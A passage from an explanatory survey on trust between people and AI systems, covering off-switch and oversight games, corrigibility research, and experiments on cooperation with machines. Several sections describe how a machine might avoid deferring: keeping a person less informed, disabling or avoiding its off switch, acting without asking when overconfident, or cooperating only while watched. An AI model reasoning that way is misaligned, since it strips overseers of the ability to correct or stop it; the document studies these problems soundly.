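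If the assistant could tell her the type of code, she would approve only the two good combinations and they would average 2. Private information lowers their average by 0.25 even when both play as well as possible, and by 1 if the assistant must always ask.

Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer in optimal play if its observations add nothing to the person's, and that it never needs to defer if hers add nothing to the machine's. The machine can also always leave the decision to the person if it can report everything it sees, and she can leave it to the machine if she can report everything she sees.

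Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant of the example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the person sees only the first digit. The best plan is for the assistant to ask her about both types of code, and they average 1. If she sees the full version number, the best plan is for it to ask about one type and run the other without asking, which raises the average to 4/3. Being asked then tells her which type of code it is, and she can combine that with the version number.

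Other attempts to encourage deference can also backfire. In some games, a machine defers less when it has less information, or when the person can send it fewer messages. In others, the machine goes from always asking to almost never asking when it can send one more message. More information or communication never lowers the average payoff when both sides play optimally. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such games arise in practice.

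A person may not infer anything from being asked. In the file example, this doesn't change the outcome, because she makes the same choices anyway. In other games, however, giving such a person more information can lower the joint payoff, so even a machine that shares her goal could gain by keeping her less informed.

Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing a person may harm her even if it raises her payoff, because the payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. A machine that bypasses her also gives her no chance to point out what is missing.

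### Choosing when to ask and when to oversee

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let the person decide whether to pay attention. At each step, an already trained machine proposes an action and chooses whether to carry it out or ask her. At the same time, she chooses whether to trust the machine or oversee it. She can replace the action or shut the machine down only if it asks and she oversees. The model doesn't require the machine to be uncertain about her preferences.

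The main theorem says that if the machine gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the person doesn't lose. It rests on two assumptions:

1. The game is a potential game. Whenever either party changes its own policy, the change in its payoff equals the change in a single function that both share.
2. The remaining part of the person's payoff does not fall when the machine stops asking. This rules out cases where she benefits from being asked for its own sake.

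If the machine gains by acting, the shared function rises by the same amount. The person's payoff rises by that amount plus a remainder that can't be negative.

A designer can meet both conditions by giving the two parties the same reward. In one experiment, Overman and Bayati subtract 50 for an unsafe action, 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for overseeing. Take a single step at which the machine's proposed action is certain to be unsafe, and the person would replace it with a safe one:

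| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine acts** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **Machine asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The outcome is far better when the machine asks and the person oversees than under any other combination. But the machine acting and the person trusting it is also an equilibrium, since neither can prevent the harm alone. As in the Stag Hunt, each needs to expect the other to cooperate. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, there is also a safe pair with the least possible oversight, and neither party can improve on it by a change that preserves safety. For learning, they prove only the weaker result that the parties will reach some equilibrium.

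In the experiments, the machine and the overseer learned to coordinate well. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, unsafe actions fell from about 15 per cent to zero. In a second experiment, language models learned when to ask during tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The machine asked at 99.4 per cent of risky points and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, and the overseer paid attention at 99.8 per cent of risky points and 2.7 per cent of safe ones. But the overseer was also a language model, trained alongside the machine on the same reward, so the experiment doesn't show that people would learn to coordinate this well.

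The guarantee weakens quickly if the parties' rewards differ. If each party's reward differs from a shared reward by up to κ at every step, the machine's switch to acting can leave the person worse off by as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's payoffs relative to the present one's. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.1, the loss can reach 40, nearly the penalty for an unsafe action.

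### Assumptions behind the off-switch result

Besides a reliable and well-informed person, the result that waiting is best depends on several other assumptions:

- **The machine already aims at what the person wants.** *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a machine is itself a difficult open problem.
- **Asking is free.** If answering took time worth 2 to the bookkeeper, the agent would gain nothing by asking about the discount.
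- **The person's answer is the only source of information.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself.
- **The machine maximises expected utility and follows Bayes' rule.** Neth notes that a machine designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn, and that exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation for many real problems.
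- **The decision arises only once.** Over many decisions, the machine might have other reasons to avoid being switched off.

### A machine that is confident and wrong

The result also assumes that the machine's uncertainty is accurate. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that the bookkeeper wants the discount, but the true chance is 20 per cent. It will calculate that it should ask only if she is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If she is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it pays without asking and loses 6 on average, whereas asking would have earned 1.5.

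Neth gives a similar example, in which an assistant is 90 per cent sure that its user would like an expensive hotel. If her answers are misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the assistant should book without asking. A more confident machine loses its reason to defer at a lower error rate.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming mistake can have the same effect. In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. One machine in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Both figures are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she tells it. An instruction to shut down doesn't help, because the machine values shutting down at 0.

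Carey argues that an off switch is for cases where other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the machine having the right objective. Programmers could instead hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown instruction. In the example, this lets the person earn 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and shutting down any machine that disobeys. But a faulty machine may avoid situations where the switch works. If programmers try to prevent this with a large reward for shutting down, the sound machines shut down too.

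Another objection applies even to a machine that starts out suitably uncertain about what people want. Once it has learned all it can by observing them, it may learn nothing new from a further "no", and then it no longer has a reason to defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as the response of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, to the research programme of Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's inventors.

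One reply is that a machine does no harm by following people's wishes if it has learned them correctly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that such a machine can serve an imperfect person better than one that obeys her literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even such a machine might lack a fact that the person knows. Neth accepts that a machine with a reasonable prior may be right not to defer. But the machine's uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard.

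In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) propose changing how the machine interprets people. In their example, one block sits on top of another, and a person and a robot will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot is 80 per cent sure that she wants B. She places her block at the side, which fits either shape.

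A robot that takes her action literally assumes that someone who wanted B would place the block there half the time. Its probability for A rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 1/3, so it adds a block on top and completes B. It would also have completed B if she had started on top. She can't get shape A from any literal robot that begins more than 2/3 sure of B. A robot that treats her action as a deliberate signal reasons that someone who wanted B would have built upwards to make that clear, so it concludes that she wants A, however unlikely it thought A was at first.

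This shows that a confident machine can still be correctable. But the proof covers only games in which each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the person's reward. The right goal must also be among those the robot has considered. The method wouldn't help Carey's faulty machine either, because that machine could understand the person perfectly and still miscalculate the value of its actions.

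Other researchers try to make machines accept correction without relying on uncertainty about preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes how to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts changes to that goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that adding a small set of objectives guarantees this kind of deference in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the uncertainty but makes the shutdown instruction a separate part of the person's message, so that her wishes about the task don't affect whether the machine should shut down. Carey's argument supports designs whose safety depends on one small, verified component, because programmers can check such a component more easily than a complete model of what people want.

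## How people play against machines

Most of the models so far assume that people care only about payoffs and what the machine is likely to do. In experiments, many people also cooperate less with a partner because they believe it is a machine, an effect psychologists call the machine penalty. They may expect the machine to defect, or they may be willing to exploit a machine they expect to cooperate. Evidence that a machine is reliable should reassure people who fear defection, but it may encourage people who want to exploit the machine.

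A bookkeeper who distrusts her agent checks more batches than she needs to. One who is willing to exploit it might claim the vendor's $100 guarantee on a few sound batches, although she would never cheat a self-employed clerk that way.

### Distrust or exploitation

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other in nine online experiments, reported in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021). In the first four, each participant played one game once, for up to $2, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. Participants also predicted what their partner would do. The researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason much as people do, and set it to cooperate as often as people had in the same role.

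In the Trust game, the first player could stop at once, with 30 points for each player, or rely on the second player. The second player then chose between giving both players 70 points and keeping 100 while leaving the first player nothing. The Prisoner's Dilemma used the same payoffs, but both players chose at the same time. Chicken, which has the same order of payoffs as the Snowdrift game, gave 20 points for cooperating alone and 0 for mutual defection. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation earned each player 100 points, and a defector got 50 whatever the partner did.

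| Game and role | Participants | Expected cooperation from a person / an AI | Cooperated with a person / an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, first player** | 201 | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% |
| **Trust, second player** | 202 | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 201 | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| **Chicken** | 204 | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 205 | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

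People expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would. The second player in the Trust game knows that his partner has already cooperated, so he has no reason to fear defection. Yet only a third of second players shared with an AI, compared with three quarters who shared with a person.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, participants were slightly less optimistic about the AI than about human partners, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference was real, and people with the same prediction had treated both kinds of partner alike, cooperation would have fallen from 49 to about 45 per cent, but it fell to 36. Cooperation also fell in Chicken, where distrust should raise it because a player who expects his partner to defect earns 20 points by cooperating and nothing by defecting.

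The results for these two games are weaker than those for the Trust game. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, both results would narrowly miss significance at the usual 5 per cent level, while the gap among second players in the Trust game would be significant under almost any test.

The Stag Hunt tests whether people simply want to beat machines, because a player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead, 50 to 0, but earns 50 points less than by cooperating. Participants cooperated with the AI nearly as often as with people, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most participants therefore seem to have exploited the AI when they gained by it, not just to win.

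The researchers then repeated the Trust game and Chicken with different descriptions of the AI. They told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and told others nothing about how it reasoned. Participants still exploited the AI in the Trust game, but they cooperated more than before in Chicken. The researchers attribute this increase partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

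A final experiment, with 326 participants, used a new game in which the second player could do the first a favour without gaining anything. The first player then either split four stars, worth 50 cents each, equally or kept them all. Of those helped by a person, 43 per cent split the stars, compared with 22 per cent of those helped by an AI. People who kept all the stars felt much less guilty if their partner was an AI.

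Exploitation also matters for machines that have to rely on people. In the Trust game, the first player gains 40 points if the partner shares and loses 30 if he doesn't, so relying on the partner gains points on average only if he shares more than 43 per cent of the time (30/70). People shared with an AI only 34 per cent of the time. A machine built to maximise its own points should therefore decline to rely on them, and both sides would lose the joint gain. Karpus and colleagues raise a similar concern that machines may learn from their dealings with people to be less cooperative.

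### Guilt and the results from Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared these participants with the earlier American ones. They used a translation of the same instructions and similar payments.

| | United States: with a person / an AI | Japan: with a person / an AI |
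|---|---|---|
| **Trust, second player shares** | 75% / 34% | 66% / 56% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, player cooperates** | 49% / 36% | 41% / 42% |

The researchers had predicted some exploitation of machines in Japan, possibly less than in the United States, but found no significant gap between how Japanese participants treated humans and machines in either game. The 10-point difference in the Trust game means there could still be a small gap. The difference between the countries was significant in the Trust game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With 56 per cent of Japanese participants cooperating, a machine playing first would benefit on average from trusting them.

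Participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt on a scale from 0 to 6, averaging 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. This fits the idea that guilt restrains people from exploiting a partner, and that many Americans don't feel it towards machines. But participants rated their guilt after playing, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done. The ratings also can't explain why the countries differ. The researchers mention a tradition in Japan of attributing souls to objects, along with surveys in which Japanese people view robots less favourably than people in Western countries do.

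People may also have a reason to treat machines differently that is unrelated to culture. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people cooperate partly to repay a sacrifice, and a machine that follows its programming may not seem to have made one. They also acknowledge that exploiting an AI that can't feel anything may often be rational. The loss then falls on whoever owns or depends on the machine, and participants in these games had little reason to think of that person.

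### Betrayal aversion

People who have to rely on a partner may prefer a machine. In 2008, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues compared a trust game with a gamble that had the same payoffs and probabilities. They asked participants in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States how likely a good outcome would have to be before they would take the risk. People were generally less willing to take it when the outcome depended on another person's trustworthiness than on chance. The researchers call this betrayal aversion, meaning that losing money hurts more if someone chose to take it.

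Betrayal aversion raises the break-even probability. With $40 to gain and $360 to lose, the bookkeeper needs a probability of 0.9. If a clerk's betrayal would feel as bad as losing another $100, the bookkeeper's loss would be equivalent to $460, and she would need a probability of 460/500, or 0.92, before relying on the clerk. If a software failure felt like ordinary bad luck, 0.9 would still be enough for her to rely on the agent.

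A simple comparison between trusting a person and taking a gamble may also reflect other differences, such as a general dislike of losses. In *What you don't know won't hurt you*, first published in 2012, Aimone and Houser therefore held the probability of betrayal fixed and varied only how the uncertainty was resolved. People trusted substantially less when they might learn that they had been betrayed, so they were partly avoiding that knowledge. By that reasoning, an audit that reveals which clerk cheated could make a betrayal-averse employer less willing to rely on clerks, though it would also deter cheating.

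*Till Tech Do Us Part* makes the same comparison for financial advice. Betrayal aversion made people unwilling to take a human expert's advice, and their later earnings fell by 20 per cent, while people with an algorithmic expert had no such loss.

If people see a machine more as chance than as a person, they should be more willing to rely on it. In the Trust game, 78 per cent of American first players relied on the AI and 74 per cent on a person. In Japan, the figures were 79 and 68 per cent. Both differences are in the expected direction, but with about 100 people in each group, neither is large enough to be conclusive.

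In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022) followed 44 people over five rounds. In each round, the participant lent up to $13 to a partner, who collected boxes in a virtual maze and then returned some of the money. Some participants met a human partner and others a small humanoid robot, but everyone saw the same recorded behaviour. Over time, people risked more money with the robot.

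In two of the rounds, the partner let the participant down by performing badly, returning less than promised, or collecting boxes that benefited only the partner. The partner returned the same amount in each case. The reason for the letdown made no detectable difference to how much people lent afterwards, for either kind of partner. But each combination of partner and reason had only about seven participants, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

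These experiments suggest that the machine penalty depends on a person's role. People who have to rely on a partner treat a machine at least as well as they treat a human, while people who can take advantage of a partner treat a machine worse than a human.

### Rewards and punishments

People may also cooperate less with a machine because of how it behaves. To separate this from the effect of the label, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines*, had 1,988 participants play in groups of four and falsely told some of them that their three partners were machines. Since all the partners were human, any difference between these participants and the rest must start with what they believed.

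Each group of four played a public goods game, a type of social dilemma. In each round, every participant received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. A contributor gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token contributed, so each player earns the most by keeping everything. But if all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

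Groups played 20 rounds under one of five sets of rules. Under some of these rules, a player could spend 4 tokens to give another player 12 tokens or to take 12 away. The table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the penalty under each set of rules.

| What participants could see and do | Machine penalty, in tokens per round |
|---|---|
| See the group total only | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
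| See contributions and reward players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and either reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions whether people thought their partners were humans or machines, so the gap between the two groups remained. It closed only when people had both tools. Among people who thought their partners were machines, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens compared with having one. Among people who knew their partners were human, it lowered contributions by 1 token, though the difference was not significant. Part of the gap may therefore have closed because people cooperated less with other people, which a designer is unlikely to want.

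Makovi and colleagues examined how people responded to rewards to look for an explanation. When punishment was impossible, participants who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing whether the rewards would continue. Participants with human partners kept their contributions steady. The threat of punishment seems to have stopped the testing, although people punished in only 2 to 4 per cent of the cases where they could. The researchers found this pattern only after looking at the data, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

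People also gave supposed machines fewer rewards. When they could use only rewards, they took 73 per cent of their opportunities to reward humans and 47 per cent of those to reward machines. A reward costs the giver 4 tokens and gives the recipient 12, so the group misses out on 8 tokens each time someone withholds one.

### Early bots and disclosure

Before language models could hold a conversation, researchers had built programs that cooperated well with people. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) developed a learning algorithm for games in which cooperation benefits both sides but is hard to achieve. The algorithm could also send simple prewritten messages. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), these messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, to about the level of human pairs.

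Karpus and colleagues note that the algorithm encouraged cooperation only as long as people thought they were playing with another person. If so, the messages made the program a better partner, but the result does not show that messages would overcome the machine penalty when people know they are playing with a machine.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment on disclosure by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues. Participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or a bot, and the researchers told them either the truth or a lie about which it was. This separated the effect of a partner's behaviour from the effect of what participants believed the partner to be. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants learned that their partner was a bot.

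The owners therefore had a reason to hide that their bots were machines. Karpus and colleagues warn that this could backfire, because people who often suspect that a stranger online is a machine may start to exploit other humans too. Makovi and colleagues add that disguise violates the transparency rules in many codes of AI ethics. They also say that giving machines eyes, emotional displays or a humanlike body has not been very effective.

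### Conversation with a language model

Language models can discuss a game freely, and several experiments have tested whether this helps. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports that agents built on these models can overcome the machine penalty. Anwar and Georgalos's experiment is especially useful because it separately varies the partner and the opportunity to talk.

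In a 2026 experiment, 234 participants at two British universities each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, and after each round the game continued with probability 0.8, so games lasted five rounds on average. Three groups played with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew they were playing with an AI. The model started each game with no memory of earlier ones. A fourth group played with other participants.

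| Partner and chat | Participants | How often participants cooperated | How often both sides cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI, no chat** | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| **AI, one chat before each game** | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| **AI, chat before every round** | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| **Person, chat before every round** | 54 | 76% | 69% |

A single chat raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that this was because few problems remained after the first chat. The AI opened cooperatively in at least about nine out of ten games in every group. When cooperation broke down in games without chat, the participant had defected first in 99.6 per cent of cases.

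The defections without chat probably had more to do with doubt than with exploitation. Suppose a participant considers either always defecting or cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for good. If the partner plays the second strategy, cooperating earns 150 points on average and always defecting earns 105. If the partner always defects, the figures are 68 and 85. Cooperating therefore gains 45 or loses 17, and it pays when the chance of a cooperative partner is above

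17/(17 + 45) ≈ 0.27.

Without chat, the AI played much like tit-for-tat, so it also met this condition. A selfish participant who knew its strategy would have cooperated, yet about 40 per cent of participants seem to have followed a strategy of always defecting. On average, that lost them 45 points a game, worth £3.60 if the game counted for payment. Joint cooperation without chat rose from 34 per cent in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three, which is consistent with people learning how the AI played.

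When people could chat before every round, they cooperated 8.4 percentage points more often with the AI than with a person. This difference was just short of significance at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.051), and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The gap in joint cooperation was 14 points, partly because that measure also counts the AI's own steady cooperation. These results give no sign of a machine penalty when people can chat, but they are only weak evidence that people prefer to cooperate with an AI.

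The two groups also played under slightly different conditions. Chats between people could last only 40 seconds, while chats with the AI could last 120 because the software needed time to respond. Most of the AI sessions took place at Lancaster, while the human pairs played at Birmingham. The researchers expected neither difference to matter.

No human pairs played without chat, so the study can't rule out a machine penalty in that condition. In an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler with the same payoffs, human pairs without chat cooperated only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people playing with the AI in this study. But the software in the earlier experiment misreported one action in ten and paid players according to the report. This raises the break-even probability from 0.27 to 0.40, which should lower cooperation even if there is no machine penalty.

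### Different strategies for people and machines

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies best described the participants' choices.

| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| **Always cooperate** | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| **Cooperate until the partner defects, then always defect** | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
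| **Other** | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

When people could chat before every round, they mostly reciprocated with a human partner, while the most common strategy with the AI was to cooperate whatever it did. This could reflect great trust in the AI, or the AI may have given them little to respond to. Someone who plays tit-for-tat with a partner that never defects looks exactly like someone who always cooperates. The two strategies differ only in rounds that follow a defection, which made up 16 per cent of rounds with the AI and 28.5 per cent with a person. The difference in tit-for-tat between human and AI partners was clearly significant, but the difference in unconditional cooperation was not (p = 0.062).

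Judging by the chat records, the AI's openness about its plans seems to have helped. It usually announced a rule, such as returning cooperation and punishing defection, and then mostly followed it. Human pairs also used chat to agree to cooperate, but they hardly needed rules. Only 3 per cent of their messages stated any rule for the game, and their typical message was two words long.

Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. These figures combine messages from people and from the AI. When the two could chat before every round, people made only about 14 of some 560 threats, so the result on threats mainly describes GPT-5.2. The result still matters for the deterrence models because a machine that carries out only half of its threats to retaliate is easier to exploit. Participants who played many games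 might have learned this.

### One bot among three people

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 participants play a ten-round public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. The researchers labelled the bot as a human in some groups and as an AI in others. Each player received 100 tokens a round and afterwards saw only the group's total contribution.

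Contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whatever the label. On average, people in groups with a labelled AI gave 0.4 tokens less. The researchers tested for and rejected a true difference of 5 tokens or more in either direction, 5 tokens being 5 per cent of what each player received. They had not registered this limit in advance. Their analysis also treats participants as independent, although three people in each group were reacting to the same totals, so the uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than they report.

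Each bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or always matched the group's previous average. Which rule the bot followed made no significant difference to what people contributed either. Since people hardly responded to whether the fourth player gave 100 tokens or none, they were unlikely to respond to its label. The experiment shows that people can keep cooperating in a group that includes an AI, but it provides little evidence about how they would treat the AI if they could see what it did.

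After the group game, participants played a single Prisoner's Dilemma with a supposed member of their group. The earlier label had no detectable effect on whether they cooperated. About one in five participants had doubted the description of the group, but excluding them did not change the main result.

### Why the results differ

People are most likely to exploit a partner in one-shot games. A second player who keeps the 100 points will never meet his partner again, so only his conscience might stop him. In a repeated game, the machine may retaliate, so even people who feel no guilt towards it have a reason to cooperate once they understand how it plays.

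Repetition alone doesn't remove the penalty against machines. Makovi and colleagues found one over 20 rounds, and the bots of 2019 lost their advantage in a repeated game when people learned what they were. In a public goods game, groups can't easily retaliate against a single exploiter, because a player who withholds tokens from one partner withholds them from everyone. Conversation helps because it lets people learn the machine's strategy before they have to test it, and it may also create a sense of obligation. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Niszczota and colleagues in which communication increased cooperation with language models even in one-shot games, where the machine has no later chance to retaliate.

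Anonymous feedback could explain why the label made so little difference in mixed groups, since nobody could tell which contributions came from the AI. But Makovi and colleagues also showed only the total to one set of groups in which participants thought all their partners were machines, and those participants contributed less, by about 3 tokens out of 20, or 16 per cent. When the researchers told some other groups that only one or two partners were machines, people contributed as much as in all-human groups.

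The presence of other people therefore seems to matter more than anonymity. A participant who keeps his tokens in a mixed group takes money from people as well as from the machine. If that restrains him, other drivers should treat a self-driving car with visible passengers better than an empty one, even if both cars behave identically.

People may also have become more used to AI since the earlier experiments. Makovi and colleagues collected their data in 2021 and 2022 and described the machines only as "computer programs that make decisions". Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Anwar and Georgalos list several studies from 2025 in which people still cooperated less when they knew their partner was an AI. None of the experiments described here varied repetition, conversation and the number of human partners together, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

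### What small-stakes games leave out

The sums in these experiments were small. A second player in the American Trust game gained 60 cents by defecting, and a full contribution in the mixed groups was worth less than 7 pence. Larger stakes may change how much guilt matters. A person who won't cheat a stranger out of a dollar might do so for a month's salary, and someone who would take 60 cents from a machine might hesitate if its owner could lose a business.

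The machines in these games also had no real use for their points. People still exploited them in the Trust game when Karpus and colleagues said that an institution would receive the money. But that institution was unnamed, whereas the bookkeeper who makes false claims on the guarantee harms a vendor whose staff she may have met.

Participants also knew every payoff and saw the result after each round. The bookkeeper doesn't know what her vendor gains by cutting corners, and she discovers a false match only if she checks or a supplier complains. Few of these games allow for a partner that is willing to cooperate but unable to do the job. The games also leave out the decision of how much to monitor, which many students got wrong at first in Zahedi and colleagues' study.

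The experimenters chose machines that were mostly cooperative or that copied ordinary human behaviour. The results show how people treat such machines, but not whether people would protect themselves against a machine that cooperated until they stopped watching it. If some of the people who chatted with GPT-5.2 would have cooperated whatever it did, such a machine could have left them with 0 points in every remaining round, when defecting would have earned them at least 17 in each.

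## Conditions under which trust is warranted

Trust can turn out well without being warranted. Trusting GPT-5.2 turned out well for most people who chatted with it, but a model that was going to defect could have sent the same friendly messages, so those messages alone did not warrant trust.

Suppose a bookkeeper stops checking her agent's work because its reports look professional. Her trust is unwarranted even if the agent matches every invoice correctly that month, because she would have trusted a careless agent with the same report template just as readily.

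Warranted trust can also turn out badly. An agent that gets 95 per cent of batches right will spoil one in twenty, and her firm will lose $400 on that batch even if she had good reasons to rely on the agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Carter's account of such cases. Trust is successful if the trustee does what the trustor counted on, competent if it comes from a reliable ability to trust the right parties, and apt if that ability explains the success. If someone uses that ability to choose an agent but gets sound work only by luck, the trust is successful and competent but not apt.

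### Trust in a stated task

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) argues that people always trust an AI system to keep some contract, a stated or implied description of what it should do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. The bookkeeper's agent might be trustworthy for matching invoices but not for keeping suppliers' bank details private, so we can judge its trustworthiness only for a specific task.

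Even "being correct" is not a simple contract, because a model's overall accuracy doesn't show when it can be relied on. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers a two-way question correctly half the time, no better than chance. Suppose an explanation then reveals that the model is usually right about some groups of loan applicants and usually wrong about others. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but a loan officer can now rely on it for the first groups and ignore it for the rest.

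Under this definition, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A company with a large budget may pay for both an accurate model and a polished interface. Users who trust the model because of its interface will usually be right, since polished interfaces tend to come with accurate models. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, they would trust it just as much. Their trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model never fails. Distrust is likewise warranted only if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it.

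Researchers could estimate how much of people's trust in a system is warranted by measuring that trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. The more trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted. The result will depend on what people can find out about the system, because they can respond only to changes they can detect.

### Whether trust follows reliability

In 2016, Robinette and colleagues staged a fire emergency in which a robot offered to guide people out of a building. All 26 participants trusted the robot enough to follow it, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. They may have assumed that a robot placed in a building for emergencies could at least find the exits.

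Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with language models in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 hard questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The table shows how often people followed the model's advice.

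| | Model with a record of being right | Model with a record of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation** | 67% | 21% |
| **Participants did not learn it** | 38% | 48% |

People's trust clearly depended on the model's record when they received feedback, while the two models were about equally persuasive without it. Participants who followed the accurate model without feedback got good advice, but their trust was unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' definition, because a model that was always wrong would have persuaded them about as often.

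People relied heavily on the model at first and cut back only when they saw it make mistakes. In an experiment that compared advisers, participants followed advice from language models 83 per cent of the time and advice from other people 65 per cent of the time.

Even the participants with feedback could have used it better. When a question has only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer. Four conversations may have been too few for people to feel sure that an adviser was always wrong. The researchers had also chosen questions that most people find difficult. An experienced bookkeeper might resist bad advice about invoices more easily, though she, too, often lacks feedback.

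### Calibration and telling good advice from bad

Researchers often say that trust should be calibrated, meaning that its level should match what the machine can do. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) takes the term from a 2004 paper by Lee and See. People misuse a machine when they trust it too much and leave a useful one idle when they trust it too little.

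Trust can be calibrated even when it has the wrong cause. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. If her agent's report template leads the bookkeeper to expect it to get 95 per cent of batches right, and it happens to do so, she is perfectly calibrated by accident.

She could also know the agent's accuracy exactly and still overrule it on the wrong invoices. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to separate this mistake from relying too much or too little. Most studies define appropriate reliance as following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, which can give contradictory verdicts. A person who does worse with AI advice than the AI does alone seems to have relied on it too little, but if most of her mistakes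 come from accepting wrong advice, she also seems to have relied on it too much.

Guo and colleagues count only cases where the person's own first answer differs from the AI's. Suppose the bookkeeper and her agent disagree about 100 invoices, and one of them is right about each:

| | 60 printed delivery notes | 40 handwritten delivery notes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is right** | 54 | 12 |
| **Bookkeeper is right** | 6 | 28 |

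She makes the most correct decisions, 82, by following the agent on every printed note and her own judgment on every handwritten one. If she ignored the type of note, her best option would be to always follow the agent, which gives 66. Telling the notes apart can therefore gain her as many as 16 more correct decisions.

Now suppose she follows the agent 70 times, on 50 printed notes and 20 handwritten ones. If she picks at random within each type, she makes 66 correct decisions on average and loses the whole benefit of her own judgement. Someone who also followed the agent 70 times, but chose the best cases for it, would follow it on all 60 printed notes and 10 handwritten ones and make 78 correct decisions. This divides her shortfall of 16 into two parts:

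- **Reliance loss** is 82 − 78 = 4. It comes from following the agent too often.
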